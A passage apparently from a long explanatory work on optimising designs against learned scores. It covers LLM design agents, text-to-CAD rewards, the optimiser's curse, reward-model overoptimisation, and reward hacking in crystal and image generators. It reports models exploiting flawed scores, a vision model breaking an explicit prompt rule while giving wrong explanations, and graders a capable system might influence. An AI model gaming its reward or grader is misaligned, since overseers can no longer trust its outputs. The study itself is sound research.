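$$R(B)-R(A)=\beta\ln(10^6)\approx13.8\,\beta.$$

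With $\beta=1$ and a score from the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 13.8 means that people would choose B over A about a million times for every time they chose A. With $\beta=0.1$, the necessary lead is 1.38, which means that people would choose B about four times in five. No lead is enough for a design whose original probability is zero.

The penalty applies to each design separately. If a million different brackets are each as rare as B and score as well as A, the model will produce any one of the million about as often as A. The penalty reduces novelty most when only a few of the unusual designs are good.

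A model trained on existing antennas would presumably have given the odd-looking ST5 antenna a minute probability, so a penalty on improbable designs would have counted against it. Apart from choosing a wire antenna, the NASA team didn't include precedent in their score, and they didn't need to because their simulator was good. The penalty is useful when the score is unreliable. It would also have counted against the lens more than 20 metres thick and the chaotic piles of polyhedral rock, and designers usually include it to avoid such results. The formula depends only on a design's probability and score, so it ranks a brilliant antenna and an absurd lens equally if they match on both.

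Worst-case planning has the same drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice's tests had never included one. They expect that asking her will work better.

A designer can keep some precedents and drop others. If the catalogue shows that people want clear screw holes, she can make that a constraint and then lower $\beta$, so that the search can change the rest of the bracket. To do this, she has to know why past brackets looked as they did. A shape may be missing from the catalogue because it broke when somebody tried it, because the moulds of the time couldn't make it, or because nobody thought of it. A generative model trained on the catalogue could give all three kinds of shape the same low probability, since none of them is in its training data. Somebody who has made brackets for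 30 years can often tell why a shape is missing.

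## Language and vision models that interpret a design request

Some of what an experienced bracket maker knows is also on the internet, in manuals, photographs and complaints. Stewart and colleagues mention Thingiverse, a site where hobbyists share phone stands and shelf brackets made by topology optimisation and comment on what frustrates them. Nobody could turn all those comments into constraints by hand, but a language model trained on such text may already associate shelf brackets with screws that a screwdriver can't reach. Yudkowsky argued that a written list of conditions would never be complete, and such a model might supply some of the missing ones.

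The model can adjust the settings of an existing optimiser and look at pictures of the results. It can also create the design directly by writing a program that draws a part.

### TO-Agents

TO-Agents, which Stewart and colleagues developed at MIT, takes the first approach. The designer first describes the full engineering problem, including the grid, the material, the loads and the solver's settings. A language model converts this text into the solver's format, and the solver computes the stiffest design for the permitted amount of material. The software then renders the result from six sides. The designer adds one comment, that the structure should branch like a tree, and takes no further part.

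A vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, revises the designs by looking at the pictures and proposing new settings. A larger model from a different family, Gemma 3, scores each design from 1 to 5. The vision model gets no explanation of what the settings do, so it has to rely on its training. It sees the earlier designs with their settings and scores, and is instructed to build on the best-scoring one. The process stops after four revisions.

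Stewart and colleagues ran this ten times on each of two tasks. One was a cantilever, a beam held at one end with a load at a single point. The other was a phone stand, with loads along the sloping surface where the phone rests. On each task, six of the ten runs produced at least one design that matched the designer's request.

That is a fairly generous standard, because each run gets several attempts. If every revision independently had a one-in-five chance of being suitable, 59 per cent of runs would contain a suitable design. Someone or something still has to pick it out, and TO-Agents prints the design that its judge scores highest.

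### One phone stand, four revisions

One of the successful runs shows how the settings changed.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume fraction, $f$ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Penalty, $p$ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Cells along the longest side | 128 | 128 | 128 | 160 | 192 |
| Judge's score | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | below 4.5 |

The vision model described the starting design as flat and plate-like, and proposed less material and a higher penalty. Less material leads to thinner members. At $p=7$, a half-dense cell has 1/128 of a solid cell's stiffness, down from 1/8 at $p=3$. The second revision had clear branches. For the third, the model also proposed a finer grid, which made little difference to the overall shape. In its explanation, the model recommended increasing one of the solver's tolerances, but it supplied a lower value.

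By the fourth revision, there was so little plastic that the solver could form only a few main members. The judge lowered the design's score, and Stewart and colleagues describe the change as overshooting, but they also think this last design still satisfied the request. The judge may therefore have marked down a design that the designer would have accepted.

The last stand contained about 13 per cent of the original plastic. The solver still maximised stiffness for the material allowed, but the vision model set that limit, and the judge's instructions covered only aesthetic quality. No score in the loop penalised a weaker stand. The vision model used the volume limit to control appearance, much as the designers Saadi and Yang interviewed altered loads to get a shape they liked. The researchers did print several of the best-scoring stands to check that they were sound.

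### Removing the feedback

To test whether feedback mattered, Stewart and colleagues ran a version in which the vision model saw neither pictures nor the history of earlier attempts. Only one of ten phone-stand runs produced a suitable design, compared with six for the full system. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the full system's favour would appear about 3 per cent of the time. The feedback probably helped, but the test removed the pictures and the history together, so it can't show how much seeing the designs helped the model.

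The judge's average scores for the phone stand followed a similar pattern, rising from 2.5 to 3.5 over the four revisions with feedback and falling from 3.0 to 2.7 without it. For the cantilever, they fell from 3.3 to 3.1 even with feedback.

### What went wrong

The vision model gave plausible explanations for its mistakes about physics. In one run it raised the filter radius, the distance over which the solver averages neighbouring cells, and said this would make members thinner, although a larger radius makes them thicker. The same revision also made two good changes, lowering the volume fraction and raising the penalty, so the score improved and the larger radius appeared to have helped. The model raised the radius twice more and the score fell. In the last revision it cut the radius from 3.75 to 2.5, and the result scored well again.

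Another proposal halved the stiffness of the material to get thinner members. For a given load, this doubles the compliance of every design and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the solver would return the same shape. The same run also shows the risk of changing many settings at once. After two revisions that each scored 4, the model proposed six changes together. The branches disappeared, and the judge gave the result a 1.

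Some runs went steadily in the wrong direction. In one, the model kept adding material, predicting that it would spread into branches. In another, it proposed raising the penalty gradually during the optimisation, which the software couldn't do, and its later proposals didn't account for the fact that the change had not been made.

The vision model also broke an explicit rule in its instructions, which prohibited a filter radius below 1.5. In one cantilever run it proposed 1.0 and then 0.5. The paper's conclusion nevertheless credits the agents with "consistently respecting design constraints". A rule in a prompt is much weaker than a constraint in the solver. If the software had rejected any radius below 1.5, these proposals would not have affected the design.

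Stewart and colleagues tested only this pair of models, both small enough to run locally. A stronger model might well have learned what a filter radius does, but it would still have to infer what this designer meant by a tree.

### Whether the judge agreed with people

The judge's instructions defined a good design as one with high "global structural complexity", and reserved a score of 5 for a dense network with several competing load paths. Complexity is a proxy for the tree-like look the designer asked for, because a tangle can also be complex. In one phone-stand run, the last design scored highest in its sequence, but the designer found it disordered and counted the run as a failure.

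Four people also scored every design, using the same instructions as the judge. The paper does not describe them as engineers.

| | Phone stand | Cantilever |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and person gave the same score | 32% | 20% |
| Scores within one point | 72% | 68% |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Kappa, one person and another | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.32 |

On the cantilever, the judge agreed with people slightly less often than chance would predict. The figures for scores within one point overstate the agreement, because a judge that gave every design a 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. This judge gave 89 per cent of its cantilever scores in that range, while people gave a 1 or a 5 more often than it did.

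The average scores for the cantilever were close, at 3.00 from the judge and 2.97 from people. Stewart and colleagues take this as support for using the judge as a rough guide. However, the system relies on the judge to pick individual designs to revise and to print, and a correct average doesn't help with that. The judge's scores also depend on the other designs in the sequence. Two phone-stand runs began from the same settings, but the judge gave the starting design a 3 in one and a 2 in the other.

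Even perfect agreement would have been limited evidence, since the reviewers were scoring complexity too. A better test would be to ask the designer which of the stands she wanted, without showing her the scores.

### Rewards for writing a part

Text-to-CAD systems take the second approach. They write a part as a series of operations in computer-aided design (CAD) software, such as sketching an outline, extruding it into a solid and cutting a hole. Developers of the recent systems typically start with a general language model, train it on example programs and then use reinforcement learning. For each request the model writes several programs, and software gives each one a reward $R_i$. Training then makes a program more likely if its advantage,

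$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The mean and standard deviation are those of the programs written for the same request.

The simplest rewards measure how closely the new part matches a reference part. *PR-CAD* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Chamfer distance $D$, which averages how far points on each surface are from the nearest point on the other. Its main reward is $e^{-5D}$, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a part at a distance of 0.1 scores about 0.61. *ReCAD* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses intersection over union, the measure from the car wheel study, but with volumes instead of silhouettes. It also compares pictures of the two parts and keeps the lower of the two scores, so a part with the wrong shape scores low even if its pictures match.

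ReCAD's data contain a precise and an abstract description of each part. Li and colleagues used both when training on examples, but left the abstract ones out of the reinforcement learning. They explain that one abstract description may fit several valid shapes, "complicating reward design".

Suppose someone asks a model for "an L-shaped shelf bracket with screw holes". The reference bracket has two arms, each 10 units long, 2 thick and 1 wide. It contains 36 cubic units of plastic before the holes are cut and 35 after. The model writes two programs.

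| | Volume | Shared with reference | Intersection over union | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bracket without holes | 36 | 35 | 0.97 | +1 |
| Arms half as thick, with holes | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.53 | −1 |

If the thinner bracket is strong enough, the buyer would prefer it, because it does the same job with about half the plastic. The other bracket has no holes, so she can't screw it to the wall. Training on these rewards would still make the bracket without holes more likely and the thinner one less likely.

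With a precise description, the thin bracket would be wrong, since the request would say how thick the arms should be. Similarity to the reference is then a sensible reward, although it still gives too little weight to the holes. By leaving out the abstract requests, Li and colleagues avoided penalising good answers that differed from the reference. They also avoided the question those requests raise of which valid shape the user would prefer. A system can therefore become very good at reproducing parts from full descriptions without learning anything about how to choose among the shapes that a vague description allows.

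An and colleagues include loose requests in their data, such as "make the base thicker". Almost any thicker base would satisfy this request, but a reward based on distance to a reference is highest at one particular thickness.

### Code, constraints and verdicts

Other rewards check more than the outline of the part. Most systems reward code that runs, or penalise code that doesn't, because a program that crashes draws nothing. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), whose system in *ConCAD* works from a picture instead of text, warn that this reward is easy to exploit when used alone, because a model can earn it every time by drawing a simple cube.

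Zhai and colleagues add a reward for constraints. Two brackets can have almost the same volume even though only one has its holes lined up. Their software searches the text of the new program for eight kinds of relation, such as mirrored features and proportions, and compares them with the reference program:

$$R_{\text{con}}=\frac{\text{matching relations}}{\text{relations in the reference program}}.$$

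With this reward included, reinforcement learning raised overlap with the reference from 0.717 to 0.734. Without it, overlap fell to 0.700, even though overlap was then the main reward. These differences are small, so repeating the training might change the order. The constraints come closer to an engineer's intentions than volume does, because they describe how the parts of a design relate. But they reflect the intentions of whoever made the reference part, so a different arrangement that suited the user just as well would score lower.

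A model's verdict doesn't need a reference at all. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, have GPT-4o score how well each program fits the intent of the request, with heavy deductions for putting features in the wrong frame of reference or assigning dimensions to the wrong things. Their total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{exec}}\,(\lambda_1R_{\text{geom}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{eval}}),$$

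where $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't, $R_{\text{geom}}$ is overlap with a reference, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ is GPT-4o's score. In principle, GPT-4o could give the thin bracket full marks. The overlap term would still pull the design towards the reference. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised overlap from 63.9 to 72.3 per cent for requests in ordinary language, but Niu and colleagues tested all three rewards together, so their result doesn't show what the verdict contributed.

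*TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on people's yes-or-no judgements of whether finished parts had come out as intended. The model learned to predict these judgements from the instructions and the list of operations. Gong and colleagues compared it with general models doing the same job.

| Share of correct verdicts | All test cases | Five or more components |
|---|---|---|
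| Reward model trained on human verdicts | 82.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a vision model | 55.3% | 41.6% |

The vision model was barely more accurate than a coin toss overall, and less accurate than one on complicated parts. In the paper's examples, it failed to notice a missing component and an error in how solids were combined, because the pictures looked almost right. The trained model may have had an advantage because its test cases came from the same pool of tasks as its training data, but it was still wrong about a third of the complicated parts.

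The judge in TO-Agents also works from pictures, but it assesses appearance, which pictures show. The ToolCAD result suggests that such a judge may not reliably tell whether a bracket has all its holes. A program can count the holes from the CAD file instead.

Although Gong and colleagues say that their annotations reflect human preference in modelling, the annotators were checking parts against a known target, and the instructions gave detailed dimensions. Their verdicts are good evidence of whether the system followed those instructions, but a buyer who hasn't decided on any dimensions needs a different kind of judgement.

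### Common knowledge and local knowledge

A general model might add knowledge of what objects are for. It could flag that a phone would slide off a stand, or that a bracket above a child's bed has a sharp corner, even when neither problem is covered in the specification. TO-Agents offers only weak evidence of this ability. In one run the vision model avoided changing the sloping face, to keep the stand working, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that it recognised what the face was for. But its instructions already required the phone to lie along that surface. The lip that stops the phone sliding off, the solid back and the flat base all came from fixed rules the researchers wrote for the final step.

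A model can't work out from general knowledge what the buyer's wall is made of or how the workshop sets its printers. It could learn from the internet that people often print brackets partly hollow, but someone would have to tell it that the coffee-cup bracket was printed that way. Taste is similar, because a model can estimate what most people mean by "tree-like", but the designer may mean something else.

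### Revising and asking

Users can supply local knowledge by correcting the design. An and colleagues compared a single request with a conversation in which users repeatedly asked for changes. Experts' success rate rose from 56 per cent with the single request to 100 per cent with the conversation, and novices' rose from 31 to 81 per cent. Both groups also found the conversation far easier to use. Experts rated its usability at 93 out of 100, compared with 38 for the single request, and novices rated it at 81, compared with 25.

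The conversations took longer, though. The paper reports average turns and minutes per turn, from which a reader can estimate the totals.

| | Experts, one request | Experts, several | Novices, one request | Novices, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per attempt | 6.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 |
| Success rate | 56% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| Minutes per success | 12.1 | 11.5 | 30.2 | 29.4 |

By this rough measure, conversation saved hardly any time per successful part, and its advantage was that people seldom ended up with nothing. The success rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a small number of trials.

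Corrections, like constraints added after a failure, help only with faults that someone can see. A system could instead ask a question before it designs anything, and general knowledge could help it choose the question. A model can learn from text about shelves that the type of wall matters, but not which type this buyer has.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to her wall being plasterboard and 30 per cent to it being brick. The right bracket for her wall is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2. If the model assumes plasterboard, the expected value is $0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6$. Asking first would raise that to 10, so the question is worth 2.4, by the same reasoning as for the balcony bracket. Now suppose that she would spot the wrong bracket on the screen and could correct it, which would leave her with a value of 9 instead of 10. The expected value of assuming plasterboard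 is then $0.7\times10+0.3\times9=9.7$, and the question is worth only 0.3.

A system that asked about everything would be as tiresome as a long form, so it should ask only about things the buyer wouldn't notice in a picture. She can see that a bracket is ugly and ask for another, but she may not learn that it was wrong for her wall until the shelf falls.

Asking the designer questions could also have helped with the phone stand. The researchers had interpreted the designer's wish as a request for complexity, and the judge scored every run on that basis. After the first revision, the system could have shown her a dense tangle and a simpler tree and asked which was closer to what she wanted. With three revisions still left, her answer would have shown whether complexity was the right thing to score.

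## Optimising against learned scores

Suppose the designer of the phone stand answers that question, and a program learns from that answer and many like it to score stands by how tree-like they look. The score will be a little too high for some stands and a little too low for others. The error hardly matters if she scores a single stand. But if an optimiser searches thousands of stands for the highest score, it will tend to return one whose score is too high.

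### How a search selects errors

The simplest way to model this is to write each design's score as its quality plus an error:

$$R(x)=U(x)+\varepsilon(x).$$

Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest score among 1,000 designs averages about $3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that. The top-scoring design is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations better than an average design, but its quality is only about half its score.

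In general, the real share of a high score is

$$\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the errors are twice as spread out as quality, the share falls to a fifth. The best of 1,000 designs then scores 7.2, with a real quality of only 1.4. A worse scorer therefore produces a more impressive winning score and a worse design.

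The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimiser's curse in 2006. Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what people expected beforehand, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. If all the scores are equally reliable, this corrects the forecast without changing which design is chosen, but if some are less reliable than others, it can change the choice. Suppose people expected brackets to score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar bracket scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an unusual one scores 4, with an error standard deviation of 2. Shrinking turns these scores into $2/(1+0.25)=1.6$ and $4/(1+4)=0.8$, so the familiar bracket is the better choice.

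When the scorer's errors are normally distributed, a longer search still finds better designs. It may not if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, one design in 1,000 might trigger a fault in the scorer that adds a random bonus of between 20 and 1,000 points, regardless of quality.

| Candidates searched | Quality of the winner, no fault | Chance that a faulty score wins | Quality of the winner, with the fault |
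|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | **1.60** |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

With the fault, the search does best if it stops after between 100 and 200 candidates. By 10,000 candidates, it returns an effectively random design with a very high score.

The shape of the tail affects which explanation of a high score is likelier. A design could score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with average quality and an error of 10. With bell curves, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, because two large deviations are much less rare than one enormous one. With a heavy tail, the enormous error can easily be the likelier explanation, and an extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality. Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking programs exploited an error of this kind by producing huge forces that the simulator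 recorded as zero.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Checking every result with people would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They labelled pairs of a language model's answers with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised the answers against a small model and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

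They measured how far the optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the reference distribution. The large model's score followed two curves, one for picking the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

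The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method and each small reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Larger reward models and more labels generally allowed more real improvement.

For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$ and returns to zero at $d=5$. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers, and all the improvement is lost at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a generator that far without sampling that many answers.

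In the bell-curve example, the winner's quality rises almost in proportion to $d$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. The downward bend in the measured curves is therefore a sign that the errors are worse than independent, normal noise. These curves come from language models with a substitute for human judgement, so a bracket designer could use their general shape but not their numbers.

### Molecules that fool a predictor

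Chemists can't make every molecule that a program proposes, so molecular optimisers often rely on a model that predicts a property from the structure. In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues tested how reliable such predictions are. They split the molecules measured against a protein target into two halves and trained a predictor on the first half to guide the optimiser. They also trained two control predictors, one on the same half with a different random start and one on the other half.

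As the search went on, the molecules scored much higher on the predictor that guided it than on two controls, one trained on the same data and one on the other half of the data. The gap between the guiding predictor and the first control comes from chance differences in training. Any further gap with the second control comes from chance differences in the data each was trained on. Renz and colleagues also found that a program that only inserted a carbon atom into known molecules did well on standard tests of novelty and realism.

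Maxime Langevin and colleagues replied in 2022 that the problem came from the predictors rather than the search. With suitable predictors, the optimised molecules also scored well on the controls. The two findings are compatible because the loss depends on both the size of the predictors' errors and how hard the program searches.

Good predictors are hard to train early in a drug project, when few measurements exist. *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) uses three main datasets of 517 to 1,420 molecules each. Its generator learns from pairs of similar molecules in which the second has the better property value, then makes similar edits to a new starting molecule. The basic version trains on measured examples, so it can't learn to exploit a predictor.

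After the generator proposes 64 candidates for each starting molecule, a random forest (a predictor made of many decision trees) helps to choose the best five. An optional version also uses reinforcement learning to raise the random forest's prediction. To limit exploitation of the predictor, Lawrence and colleagues added a term to this version that favours similarity to the starting molecule. Similarity is an imperfect safeguard because, as they point out, molecules that differ by one atom can have drastically different properties.

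A second predictor, MiniMol, gives the final scores. It is a different kind of model from the random forest, so it may catch errors that only the random forest makes. But both were trained on the same molecules, so a gap in those data could cause errors in both. MiniMol is therefore more like Renz's control trained on the same half of the data than the one trained on new data.

### New packings of magnesium

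Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) describe a series of exploits and repairs in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. Their program proposes crystals by choosing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. A neural network called UMA predicts each crystal's energy. The reward compares this energy with the convex hull, the lowest energy that any mixture of known materials could reach with the same elements in the same proportions. A crystal above the hull could release energy by turning into that mixture.

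The benchmark they used counts a generated structure if it is metastable (no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull), differs from the other generated structures and is absent from a database of about 5.3 million. Without reinforcement learning, 13.4 per cent of the generator's structures qualified.

The first reward kept rising as the predicted energy fell further below the hull. Training drove the generator into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions whose energy UMA greatly underestimated. After the team capped the reward at the hull, the generator drifted towards combinations of elements with few known materials, where a new crystal reaches the hull easily because it has few competitors.

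The next version did not score crystals with fewer than 12 reference materials near the hull, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged them. Training could discourage a scored crystal if others in its group were better, and producing unscored crystals avoided that risk. Their share rose from 19 to 58 per cent during training, and nearly all the growth was in crystals of a single element.

Magnesium is the clearest example. Its atoms normally pack in a hexagonal pattern, but the generator arranged them in a cubic one. This structure counted as a new metastable material because its energy is close to the hull and it matches nothing in the database. Nobody looking for new compounds would want it, so the team's last fix gave every single-element crystal the lowest basic reward, −1.

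The reported shares are enough to calculate how much of the improvement was useful.

| Share of 2,500 generated structures | Before training | Without the last repair | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastable, unique and novel | 13.4% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| The same, leaving out single elements | 13.2% | 17.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with at least 12 reference materials | 10.5% | 13.8% | 34.8% |

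Without the last repair, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but the yield of compounds with enough reference materials rose by only about a third. With the repair, that yield more than tripled. The repair removed worthless crystals from the count and also seems to have helped the training find more of the useful ones.

The final reward was

$$r=-1+c\,(r_{\text{stab}}+r_{\text{new}}+1)+0.4\,r_{\text{div}}.$$

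Here $r_{\text{stab}}$ is 0 on or below the hull and falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 electronvolts above it. The term $r_{\text{new}}$ is 1 for a crystal that is both unique and novel, and 0 for one that is neither. The factor $c$, between 0 and 1, discounts repeated compositions, and $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards a crystal for bringing the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of known materials.

A new crystal at the metastable limit loses only 0.1 of reward compared with one on the hull, while a crystal that is neither unique nor novel loses 1. This may explain why training didn't increase the number of fully stable, unique and novel structures, which was 8 of 2,500 before and 7 after. Generating 47,795 structures with the untrained model and keeping the 2,500 with the best stability reward produced 72, although most of the 2,500 were already known. Training did produce more new metastable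 crystals, the category the reward favoured, and these can still be valuable, as diamond is.

The reward and the benchmark share some components, so the team checked a sample using density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that no version of the reward had used. Among structures with enough reference materials, the calculations confirmed 63 of 67 claims of metastability across all the models tested, and 20 of 22 for the final model. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from errors in UMA, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the materials or would have a use for them.

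Only the lithium–oxygen exploit relied on a serious error in the learned score. UMA's energy for cubic magnesium was presumably about right, so the material would have passed with a more accurate network too. The fault was that the definition of a new material left out a requirement, just as the specification for the 20-metre lens left out a limit on thickness.

### Over-saturated pictures and extra limbs

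Image generators show similar effects when trained on scores learned from human taste. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several scores, alone and in combination. One score, HPS, predicts which pictures people prefer. Another uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether a picture contains the objects the user asked for. A third, ORM, uses a model to assess whether the picture matches the request.

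Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours and less accurate scenes. Training on the other two produced simple pictures centred on an object. None of the scores prevented warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

The results below are for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as judge. ArtifactReward is an extra score the researchers built to detect such faults.

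| Training reward | Matches request | Realism | Appearance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

HPS training improved appearance but left the pictures slightly worse overall than before, which would count as reward hacking under the definition that compares a result with its starting point. The smaller version fits this account less well, because HPS training raised all three of its GPT-4o scores, including realism, which rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Whether its pictures got worse depends on how much weight one gives GPT-4o's scores relative to the faults the researchers saw. No panel of people judged the final pictures.

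Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same request, but only one had visible faults. The researchers checked which of the two each score ranked higher.

| | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| HPS | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Grounding DINO | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| ImageReward | 66% | 3% | 31% |
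| ArtifactReward | 80% | 1% | 19% |

Grounding DINO seldom scored the two pictures differently, but when it did, it usually scored the one without the fault higher. An optimiser guided by it would therefore gain little by adding or removing an extra arm. Aesthetic Score is more dangerous as a target because it gave the faulty picture the higher score more often than not, so a search could raise its score by adding faults.

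The researchers made ArtifactReward from an existing vision model and about 200 example pictures. They refined the wording of a prompt asking the model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and used the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. Adding this score to HPS raised realism from 0.47 to 0.66 in the larger model and lowered appearance from 0.65 to 0.58. If some of the earlier gain in appearance came from excessive colour, the lower figure may be an improvement. ArtifactReward still misranked about one pair in five, so stronger optimisation might produce pictures with faults that it misses.

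### Choosing the better of two pictures

Over-saturation may also come from asking people to choose between two pictures. Some users of image generators think people tend to pick the brighter, more detailed one, even if they wouldn't want every picture to look like that. A model trained on these choices would predict each one correctly and still produce a tiresome collection.

Optimising with a weak penalty makes a mild preference much stronger. Suppose people choose a vivid picture over a muted one 60 per cent of the time, and the original generator produces both equally often. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the vivid picture higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With a penalty strength of $\beta=1$, the optimised generator produces vivid pictures 60 per cent of the time, matching people's choices. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $e^{4.1}$, or about 58 to 1, and 98 per cent of the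 pictures are vivid. If the 40 per cent of choices for muted pictures came from people who always prefer them, those people would hardly ever get one.

The same could happen to a furniture shop. Customers might slightly prefer an ornate bracket whenever they compare two, but someone who needs 20 brackets for one room may not want 20 ornate ones. Comparisons of single brackets can't show this, so finding out would require comparisons of whole rooms.

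The HPS results fit this explanation, but HPS may simply overestimate how much people like saturated colour. Showing people the optimised and original pictures side by side would help to separate the two explanations. HPS would be wrong if people chose the originals, but if they chose the optimised pictures, it would have predicted their choices correctly and the question would be at fault.

### The dispute over generated faces

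Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If a specification of a good future left out boredom, the best future by that specification might repeat one perfect moment forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Someone writing down human values from memory might omit one, as a child drawing a face from memory might omit the nose, but a model that learns from examples makes smaller mistakes.

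Her argument applies equally to a generator that learns about screw holes from a catalogue of brackets. Nobody has to write a list of requirements for such a generator, which answers the objection that the list could never be finished.

Critics replied that someone using a learned score for planning or design wants the highest-scoring option, so producing a typical face isn't the relevant test. They argued that the image that most strongly activates a face detector would probably look nothing like a person. Others answered that face generators draw samples from a distribution rather than search for the highest score, and that the most central face in a generator's internal space looks normal.

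The critics replied that sampling gives typical results. Someone who wants an excellent essay has to select unusually good ones, and so must rely on whatever judges their quality. Combining a generator with a judge helps, because the generator keeps the search among realistic essays, but it also makes it harder to reach an essay that is both excellent and unlike earlier ones. Some critics also pointed out that people can recognise a bad face at once but often can't recognise a bad plan. A bracket with a hidden crack is similarly hard to recognise as bad.

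Grace and the critics are largely describing different steps. A model can learn an unwritten requirement from examples, as Grace says, but the critics are right that this doesn't make a score safe to maximise. The image study supports both points. Janus-Pro had learned to generate images from examples, without anyone specifying what makes a scene realistic, but the larger version's realism fell when HPS became the target. How much learning from examples helps a designer therefore depends on how far she then optimises the score.

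A more general argument from AI alignment is that nobody should build a system whose only aim is a high rating from a grader. Such a system has a reason to look for inputs that the grader overrates, and a more capable system will find more of them. A simpler goal, such as producing diamonds, wouldn't help, because the system would still look for whatever the grader misclassified as diamonds. People who want a good bracket, by contrast, don't normally look for the object that would make them feel most strongly that it is a good bracket.

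An ordinary design optimiser fits this description exactly, since it optimises only its score. But the argument doesn't show that every such search fails. The crystal generator found one exploit after another, but the team fixed those it found and kept a large gain. This was possible because the program could only propose crystals, and the team had time to inspect the results. The argument applies more strongly to a system that could choose among almost any actions, including ones that influence the people grading it.

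### Staying near familiar designs

A score is usually most reliable for designs like those it learned from, which is the reason for penalising distance from a reference distribution. The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. According to *DeRaDiff*, a method for image generators, too strong a penalty for moving away from the original model leaves the new model poorly matched to people's preferences, and too weak a penalty leads to reward hacking. Trying several strengths normally means training a separate model for each.

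DeRaDiff trains one model and adjusts the strength when it generates pictures, by mixing the trained and original models. For a simple distribution, this follows from the earlier formula for $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants, a geometric mixture with weight $\lambda$ on the trained model gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}\right)^{\lambda}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda R(x)/\beta},$$

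which is what training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. In the earlier example with plain, curved and ornate brackets, an equal mixture of the original model and the one trained at $\beta=0.5$ has exactly the probabilities of the one trained at $\beta=1$. Image generators work in many steps, so the result there is an approximation, but *DeRaDiff* reports a close match on several measures. A designer could use this to look at results from several strengths and choose by eye.

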